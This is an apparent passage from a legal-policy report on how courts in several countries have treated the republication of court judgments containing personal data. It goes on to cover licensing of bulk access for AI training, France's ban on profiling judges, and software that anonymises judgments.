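Mosley ordered the owner to take down every Canadian decision containing personal information and to get the copies removed from search engines' caches. Sookman (2017) stresses in *PIPEDA's global extra-territorial jurisdiction* that the order had worldwide effect. The applicant also received 5,000 Canadian dollars in damages. The site appeared to be offline about a month later, according to Brown in *Globe24h PIPEDA ruling should be no surprise*.

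The fees made Globe24h an easy case, and nobody argued the other side because the owner took no part in the hearing. The regulation has wider consequences than the ruling. A company that trains a general-purpose chatbot on Canadian judgments with the names left in would struggle to show that this use relates directly to the reason courts name people. The maker of a research tool for lawyers has a better argument, because courts publish their reasons partly as precedents, but would still have to explain why the tool answers questions about private individuals. PIPEDA covers commercial activity, so a university's research dataset would normally fall outside it. CanLII's lawsuit against the AI company Caseway concerns copyright and terms of use, not privacy.

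The limits on reusing public information may also loosen. In a 2025 case about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, an Alberta judge held that the province's similarly narrow exception for published material restricted freedom of expression too much because it excluded useful kinds of scraping as well. The case concerned photographs on websites and did not change the rule on court records.

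### Hong Kong: links that restored a name

David Webb, an activist investor in Hong Kong, lost an appeal against an order to cut links to court judgments from his free website, Webb-site.com. The site included a directory of people in public life. One of them, a member of several statutory panels, had gone through divorce proceedings, and between 2000 and 2002 the judiciary had put three judgments about the proceedings online with the names included. Hong Kong Free Press' *Activist David Webb loses appeal against order to cut links* (2015) reports that she wrote to the Chief Judge of the High Court in 2010, after which the judiciary masked the names of the parties and their children. But her entry in Webb's directory still linked to the three judgments, so readers could tell that she was one of the parties.

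She complained to the privacy commissioner. According to the Administrative Appeals Board, which later heard Webb's appeal, the commissioner found a breach of Data Protection Principle 3 and ordered him in August 2014 to remove the links. That principle forbids using personal data without consent for a purpose that is neither the original one nor directly related to it.

At the hearing, Webb argued that such orders would create "Orwellian memory holes" and might close whole media archives to the public, as the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong privacy watchdog's order to remove names from website* reports. The commissioner's lawyer answered that the public had no need to know about these people's private lives, especially after so many years.

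The Board dismissed the appeal on 27 October 2015. According to a summary by the regulator, the PCPD, the Board found that Webb's purpose was new because his use of the judgments did not match the judiciary's purpose in publishing them. Webb had also argued that open justice was part of the common law, so he was covered by an exemption for disclosures that the law requires or authorises. The Board rejected this because no law had required him to disclose her identity. The decision could be challenged only by judicial review, and no court overturned it.

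Webb-site's *HKSAR Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data*, a page collecting Webb's criticism, objects that the Board treated "reporting and publication for general use" as a forbidden purpose and barely considered free speech. This criticism is strong because reporters routinely write about judgments for general readers, and few do it to help lawyers find precedents. It also seems odd that Webb had to remove links that a publisher overseas could have kept.

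The order is easier to defend as a narrow ruling about restoring names that a court has masked. AI systems can also restore them. A search tool might keep an old copy of a judgment that includes the names, alongside the court's masked version. A chatbot with web access might read a masked judgment, find a newspaper report of the same case and put the name back in its answer. Neither tool needs a directory of people to do this, and its developer may not know it is happening. In Hong Kong, the developer would have to explain how naming the person served the judiciary's purpose in publishing the judgment. The Board did not consider the training of AI systems.

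### China: two appeals with opposite results

Two Chinese appeal courts ruled differently on very similar facts. In both cases, courts had published judgments from employment disputes on the national website with the workers' names, and a private company had copied them onto its own site.

In the first case, the company ran a service for looking up businesses. The worker asked it to delete the judgments and it refused. In a 2019 appeal, the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court held that the initial copying was lawful because the information was already public. But it found that once the worker objected, his interest in controlling how the information spread outweighed the company's commercial interest in keeping it. The company had to pay him 8,000 yuan, a little over 1,000 US dollars.

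In Suzhou, an objection was enough to end the company's right to publish, but in a 2021 appeal the Beijing Fourth Intermediate People's Court found that a legal information website had not infringed a worker's rights. The Beijing court gave more weight to the openness of the courts and the value of letting public data circulate, so the worker had to accept reuse that it considered reasonable.

Neither ruling binds other Chinese courts, and both came before the country's general privacy law took effect in November 2021. The right to refuse in that law is closer to the Suzhou ruling, but the law also allows reuse "within a reasonable scope", so judges could still follow the Beijing ruling.

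The Suzhou rule would suit a search tool, whose operator can delete a judgment when the person named in it complains. It would work poorly for training, because most people would complain only after a model had been trained on the judgment. The Beijing rule is more favorable to developers, but the website in that case displayed the courts' own words. A chatbot writes new sentences about a person, and its developer could not defend an invented detail by citing the openness of the courts.

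### Sweden: bulk requests and a conviction database

Sweden has gone further than almost any other country in treating criminal judgments as public documents, and anyone can ask a court for one. A database operator can obtain a certificate that gives the database constitutional protection similar to a newspaper's. Under Swedish law, the GDPR does not apply where it would conflict with that protection. Companies used these certificates to run databases that let customers look up people's criminal cases.

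Swedish judges began to limit this in February 2025. The news agency Siren, whose database has constitutional protection, had asked an appeal court for a large number of judgments, summons applications and other documents from criminal cases. The appeal court agreed to release them on the condition that Siren use the personal data only for journalism and not make names, addresses or identity numbers available to the public or to paying customers (Swedish Supreme Court, 2025).

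Siren challenged the conditions and lost. In a companion case, the Swedish Supreme Court (2025) started from the principle that criminal convictions are public. But a Swedish secrecy rule applies when a court has reason to think that the recipient will process personal data in breach of the GDPR, and the judges held that a certificate could not completely remove EU data protection. Anyone can therefore still ask for a single judgment, but a company that wants thousands for a searchable database may have to accept limits on how it uses them. These limits preserve some of the practical obscurity that people lose when somebody gathers scattered records in one place.

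The second Swedish dispute reached the EU's highest court. A company now called Legal Newsdesk Sweden ran Lexbase, a database in which paying customers could search for people and businesses that had been through criminal proceedings. Lexbase included a man's conviction from January 2011. He asked the company to erase his data, but the judgment stayed online until February 2024, when the company removed it under its own storage policy. He sued for 300,000 kronor, about €26,000. The company cited its certificate, which under Swedish law left him only a defamation case, and that would have been difficult to win because he could hardly say the conviction was false.

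In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), decided on 9 July 2026, the judges answered three questions from the Swedish court:

- **Can a country exempt other kinds of publishing from the GDPR in the name of free expression?** No. Article 85 permits exemptions only for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression.
- **Can it leave people with nothing but a defamation claim?** No. They must be able to complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation under the GDPR itself.
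- **Is selling access to unedited criminal judgments journalism?** Not unless it meets several conditions.

To count as journalism, the processing must aim to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The publisher must edit or adapt the material, or at least choose it under an editorial policy, and must verify the facts and follow the profession's ethical rules. A publisher can still qualify if it publishes online, charges for access or deals with convictions. The Court also extended the protection to work the public does not see, including work on material that a journalist gathers but decides not to use.

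Lexbase did not appear to meet these conditions. The Court saw no sign that the company did any editing, had an editorial policy or was subject to journalists' ethical rules. Anyone who paid could read the judgments, whereas a document service can share in journalistic protection only if it exists exclusively for journalism. The Swedish law firm Lindahl also concludes, in *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application*, that a service open to anyone willing to pay is unlikely to qualify. The ruling did not award the man any money. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026), the Swedish court must check the facts and decide the dispute, but the interpretation binds other national courts with similar cases.

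For AI developers in the EU, this is probably the most important of the republication rulings. Fennick Legal, the invented company that scrapes criminal judgments to train a drafting assistant, could not avoid the GDPR by obtaining a Swedish certificate. Without an exemption, it would need a law authorising it to process conviction data, as Article 10 requires. A chatbot that reveals a person's criminal past to anyone who asks looks even less like journalism than Lexbase did, because nobody checks its answers before users see them.

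If a newspaper's reporters use an AI tool to search thousands of judgments for a pattern of wrongful convictions, the search is preparation for journalism and could qualify for a journalism exemption even if they never publish most of what they find. A company that sells the same tool to newspapers, landlords and recruiters could not rely on that exemption for the tool as a whole. Even for a newspaper, each country must still decide which exemptions are necessary, taking into account how sensitive the data are and how many people can see them.

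### Germany: copying a court's mistake

The Hamburg Regional Court had taken a more generous view of journalism a year earlier, in a case about openJur, a free, donation-funded database of German judgments. German courts normally mask the names of parties, but a Berlin court failed to do this properly in a May 2022 decision, and openJur's software automatically copied the text from the state's official database. heise online's *Anonymization error* reports that readers could learn that a particular lawyer was in financial difficulty and that creditors were enforcing debts against him.

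The lawyer noticed after almost a year. openJur removed his name within 20 minutes of his complaint, but he sued for damages, the cost of his warning letter and an order against any repetition. On 9 May 2025 the court dismissed the whole claim.

The court rejected the GDPR claims because it considered openJur's work journalistic. openJur decides which judgments to request and publish, writes summaries of the legal points and chooses which to highlight, though it does not edit the judgments themselves. The judges added that the exception for academic purposes should apply too.

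The lawyer also brought a claim under German civil law, which protects people's right to keep their affairs private. The court accepted that the publication had interfered with this right and could damage his career. But it found that openJur had acted justifiably, because the site was entitled to trust a court as a "privileged source" and had no duty to check the text until it had a concrete reason for doubt. openJur acted at once when the lawyer's complaint gave it such a reason.

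DFN's *Infobrief Recht* (2025), a legal newsletter from Germany's research network, reports that openJur, a free legal database that had published more than 625,000 decisions, said it could not continue if it were liable in such cases. openJur checks and masks each decision it requests from courts, but it cannot do this for those it copies in bulk. The newsletter also cites a 2021 study which found that under 1 per cent of reasoned German decisions are published each year, so losing one free database would matter.

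The lawyer could appeal, and openJur went on raising money for its defence. The part of the judgment about journalism would be vulnerable on appeal, because the Court of Justice has since required verification and professional ethics as well as selection, and software that copies a court's database overnight does not appear to verify anything. openJur could still argue that its work is academic, a question that the Court of Justice did not address in the Lexbase case. The reasoning about trusted sources would also still hold under German civil law.

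An AI developer could use the argument about trusted sources, at least for its first copy. If a court publishes a name by mistake, a company that copies the text in good faith has done no more than openJur did. But openJur won partly because it corrected the page as soon as the lawyer complained, and a search tool is easier to correct than a trained model.

### India: masking, de-indexing and takedown

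Indian courts have not settled on a rule for republished judgments. Their cases have mostly concerned Indian Kanoon, a free search engine for Indian judgments. Prashanth and Mohan (2026), in *Open Justice, Informational Privacy And Judicial Anonymisation*, call the Indian approach an "emerging framework".

In 2021, the Delhi High Court considered a request from a man acquitted of drug charges, who said employers kept finding the judgment in his case when they searched for his name. In an interim order, the court told Indian Kanoon to block search engines such as Google from finding the judgment, but did not require the site to delete it. Lawyers could still read the case, but a casual search for his name would no longer lead to it. CanLII similarly blocks search engines from finding the judgments it publishes.

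The Supreme Court looked for a similar solution in July 2022, when it asked its registry to work out how to mask the names and addresses of the people involved in a sexual offence case so that search engines would not show them.

The Kerala High Court was more cautious when it decided a group of petitions together that December. It held that a general claim to privacy could not override open justice, and it refused to recognise a right to have records of current or recent proceedings removed. It made an exception for family and matrimonial cases, in which people could ask the court to keep their identities out of the published judgment.

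The Madras High Court went further than any of them. It had overturned a man's conviction in 2014, but the judgment naming him was still online. In 2021 a single judge refused to have his name removed, finding no legal rule that allowed it. On appeal in February 2024, two judges ordered the court's staff to mask the name in the public copy and ordered Indian Kanoon to take its copy down. Indian Kanoon went to the Supreme Court, which stayed the order that July while it considered the case. Its judges doubted that a high court could order the removal of a judgment in the public record.

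Parliament has not answered the question either. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that someone has made public because the law required it. A developer could argue that this exemption covers published judgments, while a person named in one could reply that the law does not require courts to put every name online. The Act's main duties are scheduled to take effect in May 2027.

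The Delhi approach would do little to protect people from AI systems, because it relies on search engines following an instruction not to index a page. A company that downloads the whole database still gets the judgment. The person named would need a second order against that company, or an instruction to scrapers that the company agreed to follow. Masking the name in the court's own copy works better, since everyone who downloads the judgment later gets the masked version.

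### The United States: free publication, with limits on screening

American law gives the strongest protection to people who repeat what is in a court record. The leading case is *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1975. Georgia had made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name. A television reporter covering a rape prosecution read the name of the victim, a 17-year-old who had died, in indictments that the court let him inspect. His station broadcast it, and her father sued for invasion of privacy.

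The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not allow a state to punish the station for accurately reporting a name from court records open to the public. Reporters tell citizens what happens in court, and they would censor themselves if they had to guess which public facts could get them sued. The Court reasoned that a state wanting to protect someone's privacy should keep the information out of the public record. This leaves the court that writes and releases the document responsible for protecting privacy.

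This rule favors a company that displays judgments word for word. It helps a chatbot less, because it protects only accurate reports and would not cover an answer that attributed Tom Ardley's drinking to Nora Halvick. The case concerned a broadcast about a current prosecution, so the justices did not have to consider a system that copies millions of old judgments. The case also does not give anyone a right to obtain records in bulk. State privacy laws tend not to cover court records either. California's, the best known, excludes information that a government has lawfully made public.

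The main limit comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates how information about people is used. It governs companies that gather or evaluate such information and supply it for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing, even if the information comes entirely from public court records.

Suppose Halvick had lost her injury case in Ohio, and a landlord there bought a screening report that mentioned it. The screening company would have to:

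- check that the landlord had a purpose that the Act permits;
- follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible, which should include looking for the appeal that cleared her of exaggerating;
- leave out most civil lawsuits and judgments more than seven years old, and arrests of the same age, though convictions have no federal time limit;
- investigate, usually within 30 days, if she disputed the report.

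If the landlord turned her down because of the report, he would have to tell her so and name the company. This rule comes closer than any other discussed here to solving the problem that people seldom learn why they lost a flat or a job.

It is less certain that the Act covers a landlord who puts the question to a general chatbot. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in a case where a Thomson Reuters research platform had wrongly reported that a job applicant had a theft conviction. The court held that the Act covers a company only if it specifically intends to supply reports for decisions such as hiring, and Thomson Reuters had forbidden its customers to use the platform for that purpose. A chatbot's maker could put a similar ban in its terms of use.

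A company that forbids customers to use its product for screening people can still face enforcement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of marketing profiles to recruiters while telling users that it was not covered by the Act. A company that advertises an AI system for tenant screening would have an even weaker defense.

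In 2022, another appeals court, in Virginia, let a lawsuit continue against a company that had turned court records into its own short summaries of people's criminal histories, allegedly omitting that some charges had been dismissed. The company relied on a law that protects websites from liability for what other people write. One reason the judges let the case proceed was that the company could be responsible for inaccuracies it had introduced itself. The ruling matters for generated text because a language model that summarises a judgment rewrites it much more thoroughly than that company did.

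### What separates the results

| Case | Who reused the judgment | Did the court's copy show the name? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globe24h, 2017 | A site that charged for removal | Yes | Removal order and damages |
| Webb, 2015 | A free directory | Not after about ten years | Order to delete the links |
| Suzhou, 2019 | A business information service | Yes | Compensation after it refused to delete |
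| Beijing, 2021 | A legal information website | Yes | No liability |
| Siren, 2025 | A news agency | Yes | Release with limits on use |
| Lexbase, 2026 | A paid database of criminal cases | Yes | Probably not journalism; damages undecided |
| openJur, 2025 | A free legal database | Yes, by mistake | No liability at first instance |
| Indian Kanoon (Madras), 2024 | A free legal search engine | Yes | Takedown order, then a stay |
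| *Cox*, 1975 | A television station | Yes | No liability |

Differences in the reusers' purposes explain more of these results than anything else, but the test of purpose varied by jurisdiction. In Canada and Hong Kong, the question was whether the purpose matched the court's reason for publishing. EU judges asked whether it was journalism. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, the relevant purpose is the decision a customer will make with the information. A drafting assistant for lawyers does reasonably well on the Canadian test and badly on the European one. A tenant-screening tool fails both, but it can operate lawfully in the United States if it follows the Act.

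**Search by name** often made a tolerable publication harmful. Globe24h's copies were no more detailed than CanLII's, and Webb's directory added only a way to find a judgment from a person's name. This factor matters much more for querying than for training. A developer could reduce the risk by letting an AI legal assistant search by topic, statute or case number and blocking searches for private individuals, though this would inconvenience lawyers looking for a precedent by its title.

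Charging people for removal badly damaged Globe24h's case, but the Court of Justice accepted that journalists may charge readers for access. An AI company should therefore not assume that its product is lawful because it is free, or unlawful because it requires a subscription. Charging people to remove their names would be unwise.

Journalistic protection shielded openJur and the television station, but it will cover fewer databases in Europe after the Lexbase ruling. It is an unreliable defence for developers who serve the general public.

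**Masking by the court** had a less consistent effect on the rulings. Both Webb and openJur published a name that the judiciary wanted to hide, and only Webb lost. The courts applied different laws, but Webb and openJur also responded very differently to the complaints. Webb fought to keep the links, while openJur removed the name within 20 minutes. The Suzhou company also lost for refusing a request. A developer that keeps its collection up to date and answers complaints quickly would have a good argument in Hamburg or Suzhou about its search tool, but a much weaker one about a model it cannot correct.

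## Licences and access limits set by courts and legal databases

Courts rule on a republished judgment only after someone complains, often years after the copying. Publishers can act earlier by attaching conditions to the copy they put online. Nearly all publishers want anyone to be able to read a judgment, but some also want a say in who downloads judgments in bulk.

### What each kind of limit can stop

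A licence gives people permission to use a text on certain conditions. It is strongest when the publisher owns a right in the text. In the UK, the Crown owns the copyright in judgments, so it can act against someone who copies them in breach of the licence. Finnish judgments usually have no copyright, according to Baste and colleagues, who compared five European countries for the Council of Europe in 2024. Licences work on companies that care about their reputation and can be reached by lawyers. They do little to stop anonymous scrapers, and they have no effect on a developer who lawfully got the same judgment elsewhere.

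Some publishers release data only to applicants they have approved, so staff can reject or change a bad plan beforehand. Once the data is released, they depend on the applicant's honesty unless somebody checks how it is used.

A login ties downloads to an account that the publisher can close, and a rate limit caps how much each account can fetch. Judilibre, the database of France's Court of Cassation, uses both for its API, which lets programs fetch data directly. When Baste and colleagues studied it, users could download 10,000 decisions at a time, so about 80 batches would have covered the roughly 800,000 then online. The limit was mainly meant to keep the service running, and it would delay a company copying the whole database but not stop it. CAPTCHAs stop simple scrapers, but software and paid workers can solve many of them.

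Publishers can use a robots.txt file to ask all crawlers, or particular ones such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay away, but the file does not block a crawler whose operator ignores it. Publishers also use it to keep judgments out of Google. A search engine that obeys the file won't open the page, but it may still list the address if another site links to it, and the link may contain the parties' names. A "noindex" tag inside the page keeps it out of the results altogether, but the search engine must be able to open the page to find the tag. Neither method affects searches within the database itself.

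Access limits do not affect copies that people have already made. Baste and colleagues describe an unnamed European country whose government put many judgments online with the names intact. Financial companies soon downloaded them for purposes the government considered improper. The government then took all the judgments down, but the copies kept circulating.

### Five European systems

| Country | Names in the public copy | Permission for bulk copying | Main technical limit |
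|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Mostly kept | An approved licence for computational analysis | No search-engine indexing |
| France | Courts mask parties and third parties | None beyond a standard open licence | Registration and quotas for the API |
| Estonia | Courts mask most individuals in civil cases but usually name convicted people | Justice Ministry approval for the API | CAPTCHA on the public site |
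| Finland | Courts mask names | None | Only protection against attacks that overload the site |
| Norway | The Supreme Court masks names in criminal cases and sensitive civil ones; private publishers mask those from other courts | None for the Supreme Court; only three publishers receive the rest | Encrypted transfer to the three publishers |

Countries that mask names before publishing judgments mostly let people copy the judgments freely, while countries that publish names restrict access more tightly. This makes sense because a Finnish judgment with the names masked can do less harm than an Estonian one that names a convicted burglar.

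Estonia's controls may still favour the wrong users. The ministry doesn't advertise its API for court decisions, and by April 2024 it had approved six organisations, including a newspaper, a bank and a loan-management company. They aren't allowed to store personal data from the decisions separately or keep using information after a court removes it, but nobody monitors whether they comply. How the bank uses the judgments isn't public, but lenders are among the last people a convicted person would want to have direct access to them.

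Norway gives three private publishers the unanonymised decisions of its lower courts under an agreement. The publishers must remove names as the law requires, delete any decisions they choose not to publish, and use the decisions only for publication. But the agreement does not limit what readers do with the published text. Lovdata, one of the three, published about 3 per cent of all judgments in 2020, so the arrangement protects privacy largely by leaving most judgments unpublished.

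Finland planned to drop its remaining licence conditions from December 2024 by releasing all judgments under CC Zero, a notice that waives the publisher's rights. In Britain, by contrast, HMCTS (2026), the government agency that runs the courts, introduced a licence in July 2026 for analysing court lists, which show upcoming hearings. Applicants must submit a data protection impact assessment, and a panel decides whether to grant the licence. The licence applies only to processing at a scale that needs a machine, so a person may go through any number of lists by hand without it.

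### Applying to analyse Find Case Law

The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets anyone read, copy and republish judgments from Find Case Law, its online judgment service, without asking permission, even for commercial use. The licence excludes computational analysis, which includes bulk text mining and training AI on the judgments, according to the Archives' *When you need permission*. Anyone who wants to do computational analysis must apply for a separate licence, which is free. UK Supreme Court judgments are an exception because the court's own licence allows computational analysis without an application.

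The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence* sets out 29 questions, which the applicant must answer in one session. After asking who will be responsible and what the project is for, the form asks whether the applicant will:

- focus on specific individuals or groups;
- anonymise people before analysing the records;
- have an impartial party review the ethics of the work;
- publish data extracted from the judgments;
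- produce automated legal advice, predict decisions for clients, or influence whether someone goes to court;
- tell people when they are using generative AI.

The applicant must also accept nine principles and explain the risks under each. The principles include the dignity and independence of the courts, avoiding bias, and personal privacy. Under one, applicants should consider how they will prevent "jigsaw identification" (working out who an anonymised person is by combining details). Another, on discoverability, distinguishes publicly available information from "readily available" information, and makes practical obscurity a licence condition by forbidding licensees to let search engines index the text.

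The guidance includes an invented model answer from a company that summarises employment cases for human resources staff. The company promises to anonymise everyone before processing, but says it will index each summary under the case name. Employment cases usually have the worker's name in the title, so a recruiter could still find people who had sued their employers. The model answer overlooks this, and real applicants probably will too.

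*Re-use of Court Judgments and Tribunal Decisions* (The National Archives, 2024), the template for the licence, grants permission worldwide for five years. Licensees must use the current version of each judgment, remove any that a court withdraws, and prevent others from scraping their copies. They must also ensure that their algorithms are "free from bias", which no developer of a language model could literally guarantee. If the licence ends, they must return or erase every copy of the judgments and certify any erasure. The template does not mention models already trained on the judgments.

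It also excludes the personal data in the judgments. Copyright permission therefore doesn't provide a legal basis under data protection law, and a licensee who wants to train on Nora Halvick's injury case still has to find one. The hypothetical university team studying such cases might not need the licence, because UK copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a text to analyse it computationally for non-commercial research, and the Open Justice Licence leaves such exceptions intact. But this exception does not cover database right, a separate protection for collections, so a cautious university would still apply for the licence.

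*Find case law licenses*, The National Archives' reply to a freedom of information request, reports that it had granted 34 standard licences, one of which was later terminated, and six one-year licences for high-risk research and development. The Archives had refused one application, but staff often tell applicants to change their plans, so some of the other plans may not have been acceptable at first. Baste and colleagues were told in 2024 that about five applications arrived each month, so there may also be many that were abandoned or still awaiting a decision.

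Most of the licensees that supplied public statements build research tools for lawyers. One of them, Liga Zakon, said its product would let users search judgments by the people mentioned in them and see whether the same person appeared in different rulings. The National Archives evidently does not rule out search by name in its vetting, and it had reasons to approve this use, since lawyers look up opposing parties and witnesses. But this use is the most likely to expose someone like Tom Ardley, the witness in Halvick's case.

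After approving a licence, the National Archives contacts the licensee before the licence expires and sends an email whenever a court withdraws a judgment. It described no audits. Baste and colleagues report that licensees have generally complied with deletion requests, and that the National Archives once sent a formal warning to someone publishing judgments abroad. Those requests concern public websites, where anyone can see whether a withdrawn judgment is still up. A breach inside a company's training data would be much harder to notice.

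### France's ban on profiling judges

France lets people copy judgments freely but limits what they may do with the names left in them. Since 2019 it has been a crime to reuse the identity data of judges, prosecutors or court clerks with the aim or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or presumed professional practices" (translation by Baste and colleagues). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, or €1.5 million for a company.

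The Constitutional Council upheld the ban in March 2019. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to choose a court for its judges. The judges' union USM (2025) says it warned parliament in 2018 that publishing the names of court staff could put them at risk. Officials at the Court of Cassation told Baste and colleagues that the ban was aimed mainly at commercial products such as Lex Machina, an American service that compares judges and lawyers.

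Critics object that the wording covers much more than that. In 2016 a French lawyer published figures showing large differences in how often individual administrative judges rejected appeals from foreigners ordered to leave the country. If such differences are real, a person's right to stay may depend on which judge hears the case, and the public has a strong reason to know. The ban allows comparisons of whole courts, but these could hide one unusual judge among twenty ordinary ones. Replacing judges' names with codes might not make a study lawful either, because the researcher would have to use the names to assign the codes.

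Simple rejection rates can be unfair to judges, because a judge who handles weaker cases will reject more of them, and because panels of three decide many French cases without revealing how each judge voted. But other researchers can point out such mistakes, and a threat of prison also deters the careful studies that would correct them.

France had no formal system for monitoring reusers in 2024, and there seem to be no reported convictions under the ban. The ban may still have deterred companies, since few would build a product whose main function might be a crime.

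In June 2025, UNSA-SJ and USM (2025), unions for court staff and judges, asked the justice minister to support removing judges' and clerks' names from all published decisions. An article in a criminal justice bill then proposed this. According to an amendment tabled in France's National Assembly, the aim was to prevent people from profiling court staff with generative AI. The article originally covered lawyers too, but the Senate removed them because it considered their position different. The National Assembly struck out the article through amendments including *Amendement N° 6*, in which Houlié (2026) argued that removing the names would make decisions harder to understand and case law harder to analyse.

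Judges have a weaker privacy claim than litigants, at least about their rulings. They take the job voluntarily, and open justice exists so that the public can check how they use the state's power. The public learns much more about the state from a judge's record of disbelieving injured women than from Halvick's back injury. Clerks have a stronger claim than judges because they don't decide cases. This argument doesn't extend to anyone's home address or children, and threats against judges are a good reason to protect those strictly. France's ban restricts the analysis of rulings, where judges' privacy claim is weakest.

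### *CanLII v. Caseway*

In November 2024 CanLII, a free Canadian legal database, sued Caseway, an AI company that had launched a chatbot for legal research two months earlier. CanLII accused Caseway of infringing its copyright and breaking its terms of use, which ban bulk or systematic downloading. According to BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII sues Caseway AI for copyright infringement*, CanLII alleged that someone had put 3.5 million of its records, more than 120 gigabytes, on a computer with the same IP address that Caseway used to develop its product.

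Caseway's founder denied that the company had stored anything belonging to CanLII. He said that Caseway's models used only the plain text of court decisions, that nobody at the company had seen or accepted the terms of use, and that an IP address identifies a computer, not a company. He also told LawNext that Caseway had linked to CanLII so users could check its answers, and that these links might have caused the confusion.

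The court's words are part of the public record, so CanLII claimed copyright in what it added, such as summaries, keywords and the structure of the data. Richard Gold, a law professor at McGill University, told BetaKit that the claim would depend on whether the additions took skill and judgment, and that correcting errors probably wouldn't meet that test.

The two sides settled in March 2026 on confidential terms, according to *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (So, 2026), and no judge ruled on the copying. A full trial might not have helped the people named in the records, who were not parties to the case. Caseway could have defeated the copyright claim by showing that it got the same judgments directly from the courts, and every name would still have been in its system. If CanLII had won, it could have sold another company a licence to copy the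 judgments. CanLII's terms of use protect litigants only as long as CanLII chooses to enforce them.

### Crawlers and name searches on free databases

Like CanLII, BAILII in Britain and Ireland and AustLII in Australia have long kept search engines away from most of their judgments, largely for privacy. The same restrictions also keep out AI crawlers that obey them. All three databases also restrict bulk downloading. But CanLII has launched its own AI search assistant, so it objects to outsiders taking the collection rather than to AI itself.

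CourtListener, an American database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, offers bulk files and an API because it wants researchers and developers to use court records. It will usually hide a page from search engines if someone named in it asks, but it generally keeps the page on its own site. Hiding a page, like the Delhi order against Indian Kanoon, does not affect bulk copies.

Visitors can search for a person's name on all four sites and on Find Case Law. The guide to Find Case Law's public API, *National Archives Find Case Law*, lists separate search fields for parties and judges. Blocking Google therefore doesn't protect Halvick from a landlord who knows which database to search, or from an AI agent that can search all of them in a minute.

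### Whether licences favour large firms

Critics say that licensing rewards companies with lawyers to fill in the forms and restricts access to law that everyone must obey. This criticism applies most to Norway, where only three publishers receive most of the country's judgments. EU rules on public-sector data require conditions on reuse to be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and mostly forbid exclusive deals. Baste and colleagues question whether Norway complies with these rules.

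The charge is weaker against Find Case Law. Its licensees include LexisNexis, but also a doctoral student, a barrister and several small start-ups, and none of them paid a fee. The list of licensees does not include people who gave up partway through the application questions. HMCTS may be less generous with its court lists. In a February 2026 notice, the Ministry of Justice asked possible applicants whether the proposed pricing would make a licence unaffordable.

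Having no legal source of bulk data can be worse for small companies than having to fill in a long form. Colin Lachance, a former head of CanLII, thought CanLII's lawsuit was reasonable but said that Canadian developers without a relationship with the courts had hardly any other way to get judgments in bulk. Established publishers already own large collections. Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic (2023) argue in *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives* that even England's free service falls short of the full body of case law, and that the state should guarantee and fund access. They wrote as staff of Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that holds one of the licences.

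It is more troubling that a public body decides who may study the courts by computer. Nobody can find a pattern in 100,000 judgments by reading them one at a time, so being free to read them doesn't replace computational analysis. A study showing that certain judges treat asylum seekers unfairly could arguably breach the National Archives' principle about the dignity of the courts. The National Archives has refused only one licence, so there is little sign that it uses its principles this way, but their wording would allow it. Its *Public sector re-use* exempts Crown bodies from the licence requirement, so a government department can do an analysis that a newspaper would need permission for.

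Vetting is easier to justify when it protects the people named in judgments than when it protects the courts' reputation. A regulator could require a licence only for collections that include private individuals' names, and release a version with those names masked to everyone. Small firms and critics of the courts could then do most of their work without approval, if the masking was good enough.

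## Removing names from judgments by software

Masking names by hand is slow. Doan Dang and Werner (2026), in *Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?*, estimate that German courts write about 1.5 million judgments a year and publish fewer than 3 per cent of them, because manual masking costs too much. Software that masks names could make it affordable to publish many more. Universities and companies can also use such software on judgments that a court has released with the names still in them.

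### How a program masks a judgment

Software that removes names from a judgment first has to find every mention of a person. Older tools search for fixed patterns, such as a capitalised word after "Ms". Newer tools use a language model trained on judgments in which people marked the names by hand. The model labels each word as part of a name or not.

The program must then decide which names to hide. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Zurich", which the court masks when it is part of an insurance company's name but not when it means the city.

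Next, the program links mentions of the same person, so that "Nora Halvick", "Ms Halvick" and "N.H." all get the same replacement. In *Automated Anonymization of Court Decisions*, a review of systems in Austria, Finland and Luxembourg, Terzidou (2023) warns that a program may treat "JOHN SMITH" and "SMITH JOHN" as two people. Officials in Luxembourg recommended checking the spelling and keeping names in the same order before running the program.

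Software can replace a name with a letter, a label such as "the claimant", or an invented name. Spanish courts use invented names to keep judgments intelligible, according to a French working group's 2025 report published by Vie publique. Invented names also help to hide mistakes, because a reader can't easily tell a real name the program missed from the invented ones. However, an invented name may belong to a real person, who would then seem to have lost a lawsuit.

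Finally, a clerk may check the result.

### Judges, case titles and victims

Most courts leave judges' names in published judgments because the public needs to know who used the state's power. A program that only detects names will mask the judge's name along with everyone else's. Terzidou notes that Austria's Federal Computing Centre has described this problem. To keep the judge's name, the program has to identify each person's role from the layout or the surrounding words.

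Names are harder to remove from case titles. If a court masks Halvick's name in its judgment but later judgments cite the case by its title, her name stays online in those judgments. If the program masks the title there too, lawyers need another way to find the precedent, such as a case number. But anyone who has an older copy of the judgment, or a court list with her name on it, can use the case number to identify her.

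A victim's name needs the strictest treatment, and hiding it may require hiding other people's names. If a court convicts a father of assaulting his daughter, publishing his name reveals hers. A rule of masking victims and naming defendants would not protect her, so someone has to consider how the people in the case are related.

### France and Switzerland

Tests of these programs often use two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of passages needing masking that the program masked, so low recall leaves people exposed. Precision is the share of masked passages that needed masking, so low precision means the program masked text unnecessarily.

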